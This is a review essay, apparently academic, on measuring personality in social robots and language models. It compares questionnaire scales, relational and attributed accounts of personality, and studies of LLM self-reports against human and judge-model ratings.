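Ho and MacDorman (2010), in *Revisiting the uncanny valley theory*, tested Godspeed on humanlike characters and found strong correlations between its scales, ranging from .67 to .89 among anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability. They were concerned that the scales partly measured how warm a character seemed, and proposed an alternative that rates humanness, attractiveness, eeriness and warmth separately.

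A little of the overlap comes from the pair artificial/lifelike, which appears in both the anthropomorphism and the animacy scale. If all the pairs varied equally and no two different pairs were related, this repetition alone would make the five-pair and six-pair totals correlate at

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5 \times 6}} \approx .18$$

The observed correlations are much higher, so raters must also have given similar answers to different pairs.

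Bartneck and colleagues had expected some correlation, writing that an intelligent, humanlike robot would probably seem more alive and might also seem more likeable. Fitrianie and colleagues point out that two correlated sets of items may measure one attribute, or two attributes of which one affects the other. The second possibility is a reasonable defence of separate scales for anthropomorphism and animacy, since anything humanlike will tend to seem alive. It is a weaker defence for likeability. According to uncanny valley theory, machines that look almost human repel people, and a humanlikeness scale that rises and falls with liking is poorly suited to testing this.

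Weiss and Bartneck also object that Ho and MacDorman showed people video clips of robots and animated characters, whereas Godspeed is meant for actual robots. A later study makes this objection more plausible. Pithayarungsarit, Saad and Trafton (2026), in *A Systematic Approach for Validating Scales Using Open Data*, combined public data on two widely used robot scales and found only moderate support for their factor structures and limited generalisation across types of stimulus. But if results from videos don't apply to physical robots, researchers who show participants videos cannot assume that Godspeed is valid in their studies.

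Researchers at George Mason University, who maintain the HRI Scale Database, rated Godspeed at 23%. They apply 13 checks to the paper that introduced each scale. The checks cover how the developers defined the attribute and found their items, whether they used factor analysis and had at least ten people per initial item, and whether they tested the finished scale's structure, reliability and validity. The database's page, *Godspeed scale*, has ticks for defining the concepts, matching the items to them, listing the final items and reporting reliability. Four ticks out of 13 would be 31%, which doesn't quite match the published rating.

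One of the nine crosses, the one for item generation, also seems harsh. According to the HRI Scale Database's *How the guideline works*, any information about how the developers produced their items is enough for a tick, and Bartneck and colleagues name the earlier questionnaires they took theirs from. The lack of a factor analysis is more serious. Bartneck and colleagues chose the five concepts because their research had needed them, and reported alphas of .70 for animacy and .86 to .93 for anthropomorphism. They did not test whether raters distinguish the five concepts. Such a test might have revealed the overlap before other researchers adopted the scales.

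In their defence, they wrote that engineers could not wait for a mature theory and that construct validity takes years of use to assess. Some favourable evidence has since appeared. Weiss and Bartneck cite a study by Ruijten and others suggesting that Godspeed's anthropomorphism scale measures the same concept as two other scales, although all three could be measuring the same mixture of humanlikeness and warmth. The HRI Scale Database's *Why didn't my scale get a 100% rating?* explains that a rating reflects only what the original paper reported, so the database's staff do not tell researchers to avoid scales with low ratings. The System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy a product is to use, also has a rating of 23%.

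Godspeed was mainly meant to let researchers compare robots, but the results were disappointing. Weiss and Bartneck found 69 studies that had used it by October 2014, with 35 different robots. They gave up on combining the results statistically because the robots, tasks and experimental designs varied so much.

### The newer scales

The RoSAS has a rating of 85% in the HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS)* (2024), which faults it for too few participants and for items that do not match the definitions. For example, Carpinella and colleagues define warmth as whether another entity intends to help or harm, but a robot can seem "organic" or "happy" without intending either.

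The scale's standard question may be a bigger problem, because it concerns "the category robots" and not a particular robot. The correlations between words must then come from differences between raters, as in a survey about a single brand. The three dimensions might describe differences in people's attitudes to robots more than perceived differences between robots. Pan, Croft and Niemeyer (2017), in *Validation of the Robot Social Attributes Scale (RoSAS) for Human-Robot Interaction*, provide some reassurance. They used the scale when people handed objects to a physical robot, and found that the words in each dimension still formed a single consistent scale.

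A Portuguese translation did less well. Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues (2021), in *Preliminary validation of the European Portuguese version of the Robotic Social Attributes Scale*, asked 185 young adults about social robots in general. The original structure fitted their answers poorly, and the researchers had to drop seven of the 18 words. When 85 of them answered again about two weeks later, the stability of their scores was poor to acceptable. The translation may not be the cause, since 84 of the original 185 participants had never interacted with a robot and may not have had settled opinions about one.

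Other robot questionnaires have similar gaps. By mid-2023, researchers had published validation studies of 27 questionnaires about people's responses to social and domestic robots. These studies examined internal consistency for 26 of the questionnaires and factor structure for 24, but they examined other properties only patchily and never estimated measurement error. Arias and colleagues obtained high internal consistency (alpha) and a clear factor structure from invented adjectives, so the two properties that robot researchers check most often provide the least evidence about what a scale measures.

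### A vocabulary for machines

Researchers can avoid borrowing human dimensions by collecting the words people use for machines and analysing which ones go together. Psychologists developed the Big Five in much the same way, assuming that people coin words for the differences they notice in one another. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) applied the method to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*.

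The researchers gathered adjectives in three ways. In an online survey, 135 people gave five adjectives for an assistant's personality. In a laboratory, 30 people asked three assistants to do things like play a song or tell a joke, and then described each one. The researchers also searched 30,000 online reviews. Only 28 words appeared in all three sets, while 493 appeared in just one. "Helpful" and "friendly" were the most common answers in both the survey and the laboratory, while the reviews added words such as "laggy" and "temperamental". Only the reviewers chose their words without being asked about personality.

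Völkel and colleagues added 339 adjectives from research on people, then removed slang, synonyms, words about appearance and some other kinds of words, which left 349 adjectives. In a new survey, 744 people in the United States rated the assistant they had used most often (Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant) on each adjective, from "untypical" to "typical". Factor analysis produced ten dimensions, which together explained 49% of the variance.

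| Dimension | Some of its words | Related Big Five dimension, according to Völkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, deceitful, clunky | |
| Dysfunctional | lazy, moody, inoperable | |
| Serviceable | informative, accurate, responsive | Conscientiousness, in part |
| Unstable | nervous, grumpy, not easy to use | Neuroticism, in part |
| Approachable | gentle, calm, sincere | Agreeableness |
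| Social-Entertaining | humorous, playful, cheerful | |
| Social-Inclined | kind, willing, patient | Agreeableness |
| Social-Assisting | diplomatic, discreet, meticulous | Agreeableness |
| Self-Conscious | creative, proud, introspective | |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, fake | |

These dimensions differ from the Big Five in three ways. Words for agreeableness are spread over three dimensions, probably because an assistant's job is to be agreeable and people notice finer differences in how it does so. Words for bad temper appear alongside words for malfunction. If a smart speaker ignores a request, "lazy" and "inoperable" describe the same event, but a lazy person would not be called inoperable. Artificiality has no equivalent in the Big Five, because the Big Five describe how people differ from one another and all people are human.

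The count of ten dimensions is less certain. The average profiles of three assistants can differ in at most two independent ways, so differences between Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant cannot alone produce ten dimensions. Most of the structure must come from differences between raters, although some of these may reflect real experiences with the devices. For example, someone whose speaker keeps losing its connection has reason to rate it as more dysfunctional than someone whose speaker works well.

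Careless answers might also have contributed. Few people probably found Siri "abusive", so a small group who marked nearly every adjective as typical could make such rare words correlate. Völkel and colleagues excluded people who failed too many attention checks, but participants spent an average of 17 minutes on the survey, or about three seconds per adjective. The study also had only about two participants per adjective, while the HRI Scale Database recommends ten.

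Another word-based study, by Doyle and others in 2021, found three dimensions in how people see speech interfaces as dialogue partners: competence and dependability, human-likeness, and cognitive flexibility. The number of dimensions evidently depends on the question and the list of words. But both studies found a dimension for how human or artificial the machine seems, which a Big Five questionnaire would miss. Völkel and colleagues regarded their dimensions as a starting point and expected people to perceive assistants differently once conversation became more natural. Their raters described assistants from before language models made open-ended conversation common.

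### Three definitions of robot personality

Even with a better vocabulary for robots, researchers would have to decide what they are describing. *Towards a Personality AI for Robots* places personality in the machine. It defines a robot personality as a robot whose characteristic patterns of computation and behaviour differ from those of other robots and vary with the situation. The definition is meant for engineers who must turn identical production-line robots into distinct individuals. Under it, two exact copies count as one personality until further development makes them different.

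On this definition, observers measure a robot's personality and can get it wrong. The paper therefore separates fidelity, which is how close the robot's personality comes to the one its designers intended, from consistency, which is how much observers' impressions agree. If designers meant a robot to seem sly but everyone found it sincere, it could have high consistency and low fidelity. Observers still matter somewhat in practice. A model with continuous settings could in theory generate unlimited personalities, but far fewer may be usable, partly because of how people perceive personality.

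A second definition equates a robot's personality with the impression it makes, as Aaker does for brands. Two copies of a robot could then have different personalities if people find the one in a bank discreet and the one at a fairground dull. A robot that nobody had observed would have none. Fitrianie and colleagues do not use this definition, but one of their arguments helps explain its appeal. They argue that an agent's effects on users come from the experience it creates and not from the specific agent, just as different musicians can give equally enjoyable concerts. If a robot helps someone lose weight because it seems encouraging, another that seems equally encouraging should work as well.

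Dobrosovestnova, Reinboth and Weiss (2024), in *Towards an Integrative Framework for Robot Personality Research*, define robot personality as a "complex assemblage" of components. Some come from the robot's design and some from the people who deal with it, and the whole belongs neither to the robot nor to the person perceiving it. They think researchers have relied too much on stable traits that designers can build in and on how people with certain traits react to robots. They want the research to include what psychologists call adaptations, such as the goals and habits someone develops in a particular role, and narratives, the stories that give a life its meaning. A woman who tells visitors that her robot vacuum cleaner is afraid of the stairs may be supplying a narrative of this kind.

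### The case for a relational view

Some evidence for this relational view comes from ratings that depend on a combination of robot, person and setting. In the experiment by Nass and colleagues, neither computer seemed more competent overall, but people found the one that matched their own personality more competent, so how competent the dominant computer seemed depended on who was judging it. Weiss and Bartneck report that people judged NAO more intelligent when it played a doctor than when it played a patient.

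These results are also compatible with the view that personality is just an impression, since impressions can depend on the person and the setting. The relational view has a better argument in the case of robots that respond to their users, because there the person affects the robot's behaviour as well as the rating. Suppose that a robot's warmth in a conversation, $w$, depends on its own baseline, $a$, and on how strongly it mirrors the user's warmth, $u$. The user has a baseline, $c$, and mirrors the robot in turn:

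$$w = a + bu, \qquad u = c + dw$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$w = \frac{a + bc}{1 - bd}$$

Suppose a robot and its user mirror each other with a strength of 0.5. A robot with a baseline of 2 will reach a warmth of about 3.3 with a reserved user whose baseline is 1, and about 4.7 with a friendly user whose baseline is 3. A second robot with a baseline of 3 will also reach about 4.7 with the reserved user. Someone who watched only the two conversations that reached 4.7 could not tell which robot was warmer by design. Asking the users would not help either, because each has seen only the behavior she helped to produce. If the robots also remember past conversations, identical copies may grow steadily less alike in different homes.

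A defender of the computational definition can accept all of this and reply that the robot's personality consists of $a$ and $b$, which stay the same whoever the user is. A researcher can estimate them by pairing the robot with many users. *Towards a Personality AI for Robots* already allows behaviour to vary with the situation, and the user is part of the situation. The relational view adds something only if particular pairings have effects that nobody could predict from the separate tendencies of the robot and the user.

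### What could count against it

An experiment could look for such effects by having every participant talk to every robot more than once. Participants would rate the robots, and independent judges would rate the robots' behaviour from recordings, so that researchers could tell a change in the robot from a change in the participant's impression of it. Suppose the robots kept the same order of warmth with every user, and their behaviour with new users closely matched predictions from separate measurements of robot and user. The lasting target-by-rater effect would then be close to zero in the participants' ratings as well. This would count against the relational view, because separate properties of the robot and the person would together explain everything the pairing was supposed to explain.

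Some attributes may depend on the observer more than others do. Nass and colleagues' scripts changed how dominant the computers seemed on average, but not how competent they seemed. Perhaps a robot's dominance comes mostly from the robot itself, while its apparent competence depends more on the person interacting with it.

Large pairing effects would not prove the relational view either. Penicillin gives only some patients a rash, but its chemical structure still belongs to the drug alone. Dobrosovestnova and colleagues would need a further reason to apply the word "personality" to what happens in an encounter rather than to the tendencies each side brings to it. Their definition would also fit small pairing effects, since the fixed tendencies of robot and user could still count as components of an assemblage. That is acceptable in a framework for organising research, which can be useful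 without making predictions, but successful experiments cannot confirm such a framework in the way they could confirm a theory.

Existing robot experiments can do little to settle the matter, because most of them had each person meet one version of a robot once.

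## The case for treating a language model's personality as attributed

Someone who talks to a chatbot after a bad day probably wants it to seem kind and patient, and the company that sells it wants the same. On the view that a language model's personality is attributed, "personality" need only mean this impression. The view extends Aaker's definition of brand personality to chatbots. A researcher can find out whether a chatbot is patient in this sense by asking its users, without knowing how the model works or whether it has anything like a temperament.

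In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) study how people perceive chatbots, "independent of their cognitive mechanisms". Someone who sees a chatbot as humanlike may trust it too much or tell it private things, and this matters whatever is going on inside the model.

A second argument is that personality tests seem to measure little in language models beyond attributed personality. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) list six features that psychologists commonly expect of a personality trait: it is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and it distinguishes individuals, influences behaviour and usefully summarises that behaviour. They conclude that models' answers to Big Five questionnaires fully satisfy none of the six. Scores change with the wording of the prompt,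 most models give much the same flattering profile, and items such as "I am the life of the party" hardly apply. They suggest that the tests may still provide a useful vocabulary for describing patterns of interaction that users value.

This supports the attributed view only in part. The evidence that Zierahn and colleagues review is mixed rather than negative on several of the six features. They also think models may have stable characteristics of another kind, such as how strictly they follow instructions, but they object to using human tests to find them.

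### Self-reports and impressions of 500 chatbots

If a chatbot's personality is the impression it makes, its answers about itself are useful only if they match that impression. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether they match, using 500 chatbots running on GPT-4o. Each chatbot's instructions contained five adjectives from the high or low end of one Big Five trait, strengthened with "extremely" ("extremely kind, extremely honest"). The instructions also gave it one of five jobs: interviewing job applicants, helping with problems in public service, listening to personal troubles, planning trips or teaching.

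Each chatbot answered three Big Five questionnaires with its personality instruction in place. Then 500 people each did a task with one chatbot and rated it on 15 statements. The chatbots' answers were consistent, with an average correlation of .85 between questionnaires. But they matched users' ratings reasonably well only for agreeableness (.58). For the other four traits, the correlation ranged from .20 to .33.

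The ratings also show how strongly users perceived the effect of each instruction. The table gives the published means, averaged over the five jobs, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Trait in the instruction | Users' rating if set low | Users' rating if set high | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.69 | 4.11 | 2.42 |
| Neuroticism | 1.79 | 2.76 | 0.97 |
| Extraversion | 3.27 | 4.00 | 0.73 |
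| Conscientiousness | 3.55 | 4.14 | 0.59 |
| Openness | 3.29 | 3.75 | 0.47 |

Users rated even the chatbots instructed to be extremely neurotic below the midpoint for neuroticism. A chatbot instructed to be "extremely anxious" can easily agree that it worries a lot, but users saw only the conversation, and someone planning a holiday may give it little to worry about. Ratings also depended on the chatbot's job. Among the travel planners, users rated the conscientious chatbots at 4.60 and the unconscientious ones at 3.20. Among the chatbots that listened to personal troubles, the two groups scored 3.93 and 3.97. A travel planner can show carelessness by forgetting the hotel, and a listener has fewer chances to show it.

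For a company deciding how to test its chatbot, the most important result is probably that users' ratings of their experience correlated much more strongly with the personality they perceived than with the chatbot's self-reports. The correlations were as high as .76 for perceived traits, but at most .19 for self-reports. Some of this gap is artificial, because the same person rated both the chatbot's personality and the experience. As with brands, liking the chatbot can raise both ratings, but it can't affect the chatbot's self-reports.

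Each chatbot had only one rater, which also lowers the match with self-reports because no other ratings could average out that person's quirks. Zou and colleagues cite an average correlation of .36 between people's self-reports and ratings by others who know them. The chatbots' correlations were lower for most traits, but not dramatically lower.

### A questionnaire written for models

Poor self-reports might also result from the questionnaire. Earlier studies that found gaps between models' self-reports and their behaviour, such as *The Personality Illusion* (2025), used questionnaires written for people. If the Big Five are the wrong dimensions for describing models, even an accurate self-description might predict little about their behaviour.

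Contreras wrote his 300 items to rule out this explanation. For each of 12 ways researchers had found models to differ, such as flattering agreement and hedging, he wrote 20 statements and five multiple-choice scenarios. One statement reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". He tested 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and gave each item in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

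He ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements, without the scenarios, and kept 100 statements in five factors. With only 25 models, the factors could depend on which models he included, just as Aaker's could depend on her choice of 37 brands. The same factors appeared in two halves of the data, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so leaving out one developer at a time is a better check. Four of the factors changed little in that check, but the fifth, verbosity, changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

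To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor. One asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that invited strong opinions without requiring them. Each model answered every request five times, which produced 2,500 replies. Three judging models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each rated every reply except those from their own developer's models. The 151 human raters gave 906 ratings, or about 36 per model, to a subset of 300 replies.

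| Factor | What a high score means | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judging models | Humans and judging models | Reliability of human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts, engages, organises its answers | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | keeps to the request, withholds judgement | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
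| Boldness | original, confident, opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 | |

The first three columns of numbers are correlations across the 25 models. Humans and judging models largely agreed about which models were guarded, but the models' self-reports did not help predict those judgments. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below average for guardedness on its self-report but almost two standard deviations above average in human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below average on its self-report, but people found it slightly more guarded than most.

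Noise in the human ratings can't explain the whole gap. If a perfectly reliable questionnaire measured exactly what the raters were judging, its correlation with their scores would be

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{yy}}$$

where $r_{yy}$ is the reliability of the human scores. For guardedness this ceiling is about .79, far above the observed −.14. For verbosity it is about .56, so the observed .40 is roughly 71% of the highest value that Contreras could have found.

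Verbosity may be an exception because it is easy to observe. But models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably more words (the correlation was .12), so the self-reports may have reflected unrequested extras more than length. With only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for the .40 is also wide, from −.18 to .70. The intervals for all five factors include zero, and some reach quite high values, while the interval for the average is much narrower (−.07 to .18). The study is therefore better evidence against a good match overall than against a match on any particular factor.

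### How much of the impression comes from the model

The .51 agreement between humans and judging models is for averages over many replies. On individual replies, human raters agreed with each other only modestly, with values from .18 to .43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people reading the same restaurant recommendations could easily disagree about whether they were bold.

The reliability of the human scores allows a rough estimate of the share of target variance in single ratings. Solving the formula for averaged brand ratings the other way, for a reliability of $R$ from $n$ ratings per model, gives

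$$\text{share} = \frac{R}{n - (n-1)R}$$

With 36 ratings per model, the share is about 4% for guardedness and just over 1% for verbosity and deference. The corresponding estimates for the three rocks ranged from 9% to 35%.

This comparison is unfair to the models in some ways. The photographs of the rocks never changed, whereas each model wrote replies to 20 different requests, only four of which concerned any one factor. A request for a recipe gives a model little opportunity to be guarded. Contreras also chose the 300 replies to cover a wide range of the judging models' scores, which probably increased the variation within each model. Several ratings of the same reply are also not independent, so the percentages are only approximate.

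Even so, raters apparently learned little about a model from a single reply. A defender of the attributed view can accept this, since a regular user sees hundreds of replies and could gradually form a stable impression. But it matters whose impression the researcher measures, because someone who has used a model every day for a year might describe it quite differently from a stranger who has read two of its answers.

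Longer conversations can also create impressions that single replies don't. Ibrahim and colleagues had a simulated user talk to four models from 2024 for five exchanges at a time, and looked for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body. Most of these behaviours first appeared in a later exchange, rather than the opening one, more than half the time. Researchers who judge a model from its opening reply could miss much of what makes it seem like a person.

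### Judging models as raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many researchers have other models rate the replies. On the attributed view, this makes sense only if those models' ratings resemble those of the people whose impressions matter.

Language models can judge a chatbot's behaviour when the questions are narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues used three models to judge whether each message contained a particular behaviour, and counted it if at least two agreed that it did. The judging models agreed with human raters about as often as the human raters agreed with one another. In a separate experiment, 1,101 people talked to a chatbot that showed either many or few of the behaviours, and their impressions of how humanlike it was matched the automated results. So the behaviours that the judging models counted seem to affect how humanlike a chatbot appears.

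Broader judgements are riskier. Contreras found that the models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated at .53 with the judging models' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings. A researcher without human raters would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

Contreras tested whether one shared attribute could explain all three sets of scores. Suppose that it has correlations of $a$ with the self-reports, $b$ with the judging models' ratings and $c$ with the human ratings, and that the scores otherwise have nothing in common. Self-reports and human ratings should then have a correlation of $ac$. Multiplying the other two correlations gives

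$$(ab)(bc) = ab^2c \leq ac$$

because $b^2$ cannot exceed 1. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings should therefore be at least .53 × .59, or about .31, instead of .18. This suggests that the self-reports and the judging models share something that people don't, perhaps an idea of what a good assistant sounds like. But with 25 models the shortfall could be chance. The direct comparison of .53 with .18 was only just significant (p = .04), and Contreras made no correction for the number of comparisons.

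When rating verbosity, judging models also relied more on length than people did. Their ratings correlated at .87 with word count, compared with .44 for people's ratings. A reader may not find a long answer wordy if she needed all of it.

In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) gave several observer models a relationship to the model under study, such as friend, relative or coworker, and had them interact with it before rating its Big Five traits. The method copies the way psychologists collect ratings from people who know someone. It could give the observer models more evidence to judge from, but it can't remove a bias they all share. The friends' ratings in the longevity study were also useful because they predicted an outcome outside the questionnaires, and ratings by observer models need a similar test.

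### The same personality in different roles

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* tests whether the same personality instruction produces the same impression in different circumstances. GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. Its instructions either described one Big Five trait as high or left personality out. They also called for speech that was as emotional as possible, as rational as possible or in no particular style. Each of the 54 combinations had 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the traits that GPT-5.2 expressed.

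The table gives the estimated share of variation in the English ratings that came from each kind of instruction. The remainder came from combinations of instructions and from differences between dialogues with the same instructions. The last column gives the correlation between Gemini's ratings and those of a second judging model, OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Trait | Personality instruction | Role | Style | Correlation between judging models |
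|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% | .76 |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% | .77 |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% | .82 |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% | .50 |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% | .90 |

Asking GPT-5.2 for a rational style apparently makes it seem more conscientious than asking it to be conscientious. When it was told to be conscientious, an emotional style made it seem less so in casual chat, but not in the shop. How neurotic it seemed depended mostly on the personality instruction, perhaps because the wording was so strong. The instruction was to be "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying", and in casual chat it produced the highest possible neuroticism rating in every style.

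These percentages depend on the instructions the researchers chose, and a wider range of roles might have made role more important. All the ratings came from models acting as judges, and the study treats agreement between them as evidence of consistency, not of how people would react. Agreement was weakest for agreeableness, the trait that users in Zou's experiment recognised most easily.

The results suggest that designers should test a chatbot's personality in the role it will have, since a personality that works in casual chat may disappear when the chatbot acts as a shop assistant. The same model rated all the dialogues, so the ratings changed because GPT-5.2's words did. The results therefore don't show that personality depends on who is judging it. People also behave differently at work and at home without lacking a personality, a parallel the study draws. The study concludes that its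 findings do not imply that language models have personality in the psychological sense, though the findings don't rule it out either.

### Whether the impression affects trust

The attributed view is more useful if impressions affect what people do. In *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025), 150 people each planned a day in New York with one of three GPT-4o assistants. The assistants' instructions set five personality traits all to low, all to medium or all to high, with neuroticism reversed and treated as emotional stability. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 5.30 for the low assistant, 5.79 for the medium and 5.52 for the high. Willingness to adopt the assistant followed the same pattern, at 4.31, 5.26 and 4.58.

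Rahman and Desai conclude that a moderate amount of personality works best. But an assistant that scores low on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability is unkind, careless and anxious rather than faint in personality, and people may have trusted it less for those reasons. The comparison between the medium and high assistants is more relevant to their conclusion, and the differences in trust and willingness to adopt between those two were not statistically significant. People did find the medium assistant more likeable and more intelligent than the high one.

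The participants also never rated the assistants' traits. Rahman and Desai instead checked the instructions by giving the model personality questionnaires. Its answers fell in the intended range every time for the low and high assistants and 90% of the time for the medium one. Given Zou and colleagues' results, this is weak evidence that users saw the intended traits. The experiment shows that the instructions affected people's opinions of the assistant, presumably through the impression it made, but it doesn't show which impression was responsible.

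Similarity between user and assistant correlated at .23 to .30 with the six opinions participants gave. However, most participants' own scores were closer to the medium settings than to the low ones, so similarity was hard to separate from the version of the assistant. Once the analysis controlled for version, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) let 60 people set a chatbot's personality for different tasks. Their average trust in the chatbot afterwards was 3.85, compared with 3.57 for automation in general beforehand. People might trust any chatbot more after using it successfully, but the comparison had no fixed-personality group to test this.

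A better experiment would have one group of people rate the traits of several chatbots, and a second group use the chatbots and decide which to keep. If the first group's ratings predicted the second group's choices, the link could not be due to the same person liking a chatbot and therefore both rating it highly and keeping it. That result would be good evidence that attributed personality matters, and researchers could obtain it without knowing whether the chatbots possess any traits.

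### What follows from poor self-reports

One objection is that these studies discredit the self-reports without showing that the traits are absent. Friends' ratings also predicted better than self-reports in the longevity study, but that doesn't mean the participants had no personalities. The correlation of .36 between self-reports and others' ratings also comes from people, who certainly have traits. A model could have a strong tendency to refuse requests and still describe itself inaccurately.

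Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour match. Developers may care especially about caution, so models might describe themselves as careful whether or not they are. He also found that statements and multiple-choice scenarios about the same kinds of behaviour ranked the models almost independently, with an average correlation of −.07. Two sets of self-reports that disagree this much can't both be good evidence about the models' traits, and it is unsurprising that they didn't match the human ratings.

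Better questions might produce better self-reports. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* argues that earlier studies relied on broad traits, which predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. Those studies also asked the questions in one conversation and observed the behaviour in another, and did little to match the circumstances. The paper instead tries questions about a model's intention to do a specific thing. Contreras's statements were more specific than the Big Five, but he too separated the questions from the behaviour.

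Humans and judging models also could hardly have agreed about which models were guarded unless the replies differed in some consistent way. That difference need not be caution itself, since listeners agree about which voices sound trustworthy without detecting trustworthiness. But the models do behave differently, and someone who believes that models possess traits can reasonably ask why.

A defender of the attributed view can accept all of this, because a measure of impressions can be valid whether or not anything lies behind them. A survey of how safe a street feels is valid if it records how safe people feel there, even if the police know the street is dangerous. Likewise, ratings of a chatbot's patience can validly measure how patient it seems, whether that impression comes from a stable tendency, a line in its instructions or a polite turn of phrase. The defender needs evidence that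 the ratings reflect what users think, but does not have to explain why the self-reports fail.

This reply supports the claim that observer ratings measure attributed personality, but not the stronger claim that a model has no other kind. The low correlations with self-reports and the changes between roles cannot establish the stronger claim, because both could also occur if a model had traits, described them badly and expressed them differently in different roles.

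The modest claim is enough when users care mainly about how a model comes across. If someone wants a cheerful partner for practising Spanish, a chatbot that reliably seems cheerful gives her most of what she wants. But someone who lets a model manage her savings also wants to know whether it will stay careful when nobody is checking. Her impression of its carefulness is a good guide only if the model behaves elsewhere much as it does in their conversations, and that depends on the model's own tendencies.

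## The case that language models possess traits of their own

The simplest reason to think that a language model can have traits of its own, even if a brand cannot, is that a model acts. Shoppers form an impression of a brand, but its owners make the product, set the price and pay for the advertisements. A language model that manages someone's savings chooses which funds to buy and whether to mention their fees, often in circumstances that nobody planned for. If it avoids risky funds month after month, that is a fact about the model, even if the customer never looks at her account.

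| Target | Does it act? | Does it respond to situations nobody scripted? | Can someone change its insides? | Does the change alter its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | No, though the people who run it do | No | Only in the sense of changing the company's staff and habits | The company's behaviour, yes |
| Rock | No | No | Yes, with a hammer | No, because it has no behaviour |
| Scripted robot | Yes | No, or only with a line meant for something else | Yes, by editing the script | Yes, in the way the edit specifies |
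| Language model | Yes | Yes | Yes, by retraining it or altering its internal activity | Yes, sometimes in ways nobody specified |

The scripted robot is much like the model in the last two columns. Its engineers can change its behaviour by editing the script, so the fact that an internal change alters a machine's behaviour does not show that the machine has a trait. The ability to respond to new situations matters more. Someone can predict what the scripted robot will do by reading its script, but a model has no such script, so predicting its behaviour requires a general description, such as "cautious with other people's money". If the description keeps working in situations it was not based on, it captures something about the model. Such a tendency would already count as personality under the definition of robot personality as a characteristic pattern of computation and behaviour.

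But new behaviour is evidence of a trait only if it follows a consistent pattern. A model that bought government bonds in January and lottery tickets in February would be responding to new situations without showing any tendency. Researchers have to find out whether models' behaviour follows such patterns.

### A thin claim and a thick claim

The claim that models have traits has a thin and a thick version. The thin version is that a model has stable behavioural tendencies, such as refusing ambiguous requests more often than other models do, on new topics as well as familiar ones. The thick version is that these tendencies form a human kind of personality. *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) quotes a definition of human personality as "a relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic" that people infer from someone's behaviour, attitudes, feelings and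 habits. In people, such characteristics also tend to occur in familiar combinations, and they belong to one individual with a history.

*A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (2026) rejects the thick claim, arguing that models lack consciousness, autobiographical memory and internal states, and show at most "personality expression", meaning statistical regularities in what they write. This comes close to accepting the thin claim, which is all that possessing a personality requires.

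### Test scores that carry over into writing

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues gave personality tests to 18 models and checked the scores against the standards psychologists use for people. Their 2023 paper, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

Checking a test requires scores that vary, but a single model is only one respondent. The researchers therefore varied the prompts, combining 50 short biographies (one begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answers. Each model took a 300-item Big Five test and a separate 44-item one under all 1,250 combinations. It saw each statement on its own so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

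If both tests measure the same traits, their scores should correlate. The table shows the average correlation for four base models, which are trained only to continue text, and for versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | .05 | .87 |
| Llama 2 7B | −.01 | .59 |
| Mistral 7B | .03 | .28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | .04 | .80 |

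The highest average was .90, for GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model. In the larger instruction-trained models, the scores also correlated with other questionnaires in many of the ways psychologists find in people. For example, profiles with higher agreeableness scores had lower aggression scores.

Next, the researchers tried to set the models' traits. They described a personality with 104 adjectives, modified by words such as "a bit" and "extremely" to give nine levels for each trait. In 11 of 12 models, the requested level correlated with the test score at .80 or higher on average. Four models then wrote social media posts under the same instructions, and a program that estimates personality from text rated the posts. The test scores correlated with those ratings at .67 on average, compared with .38 for people.

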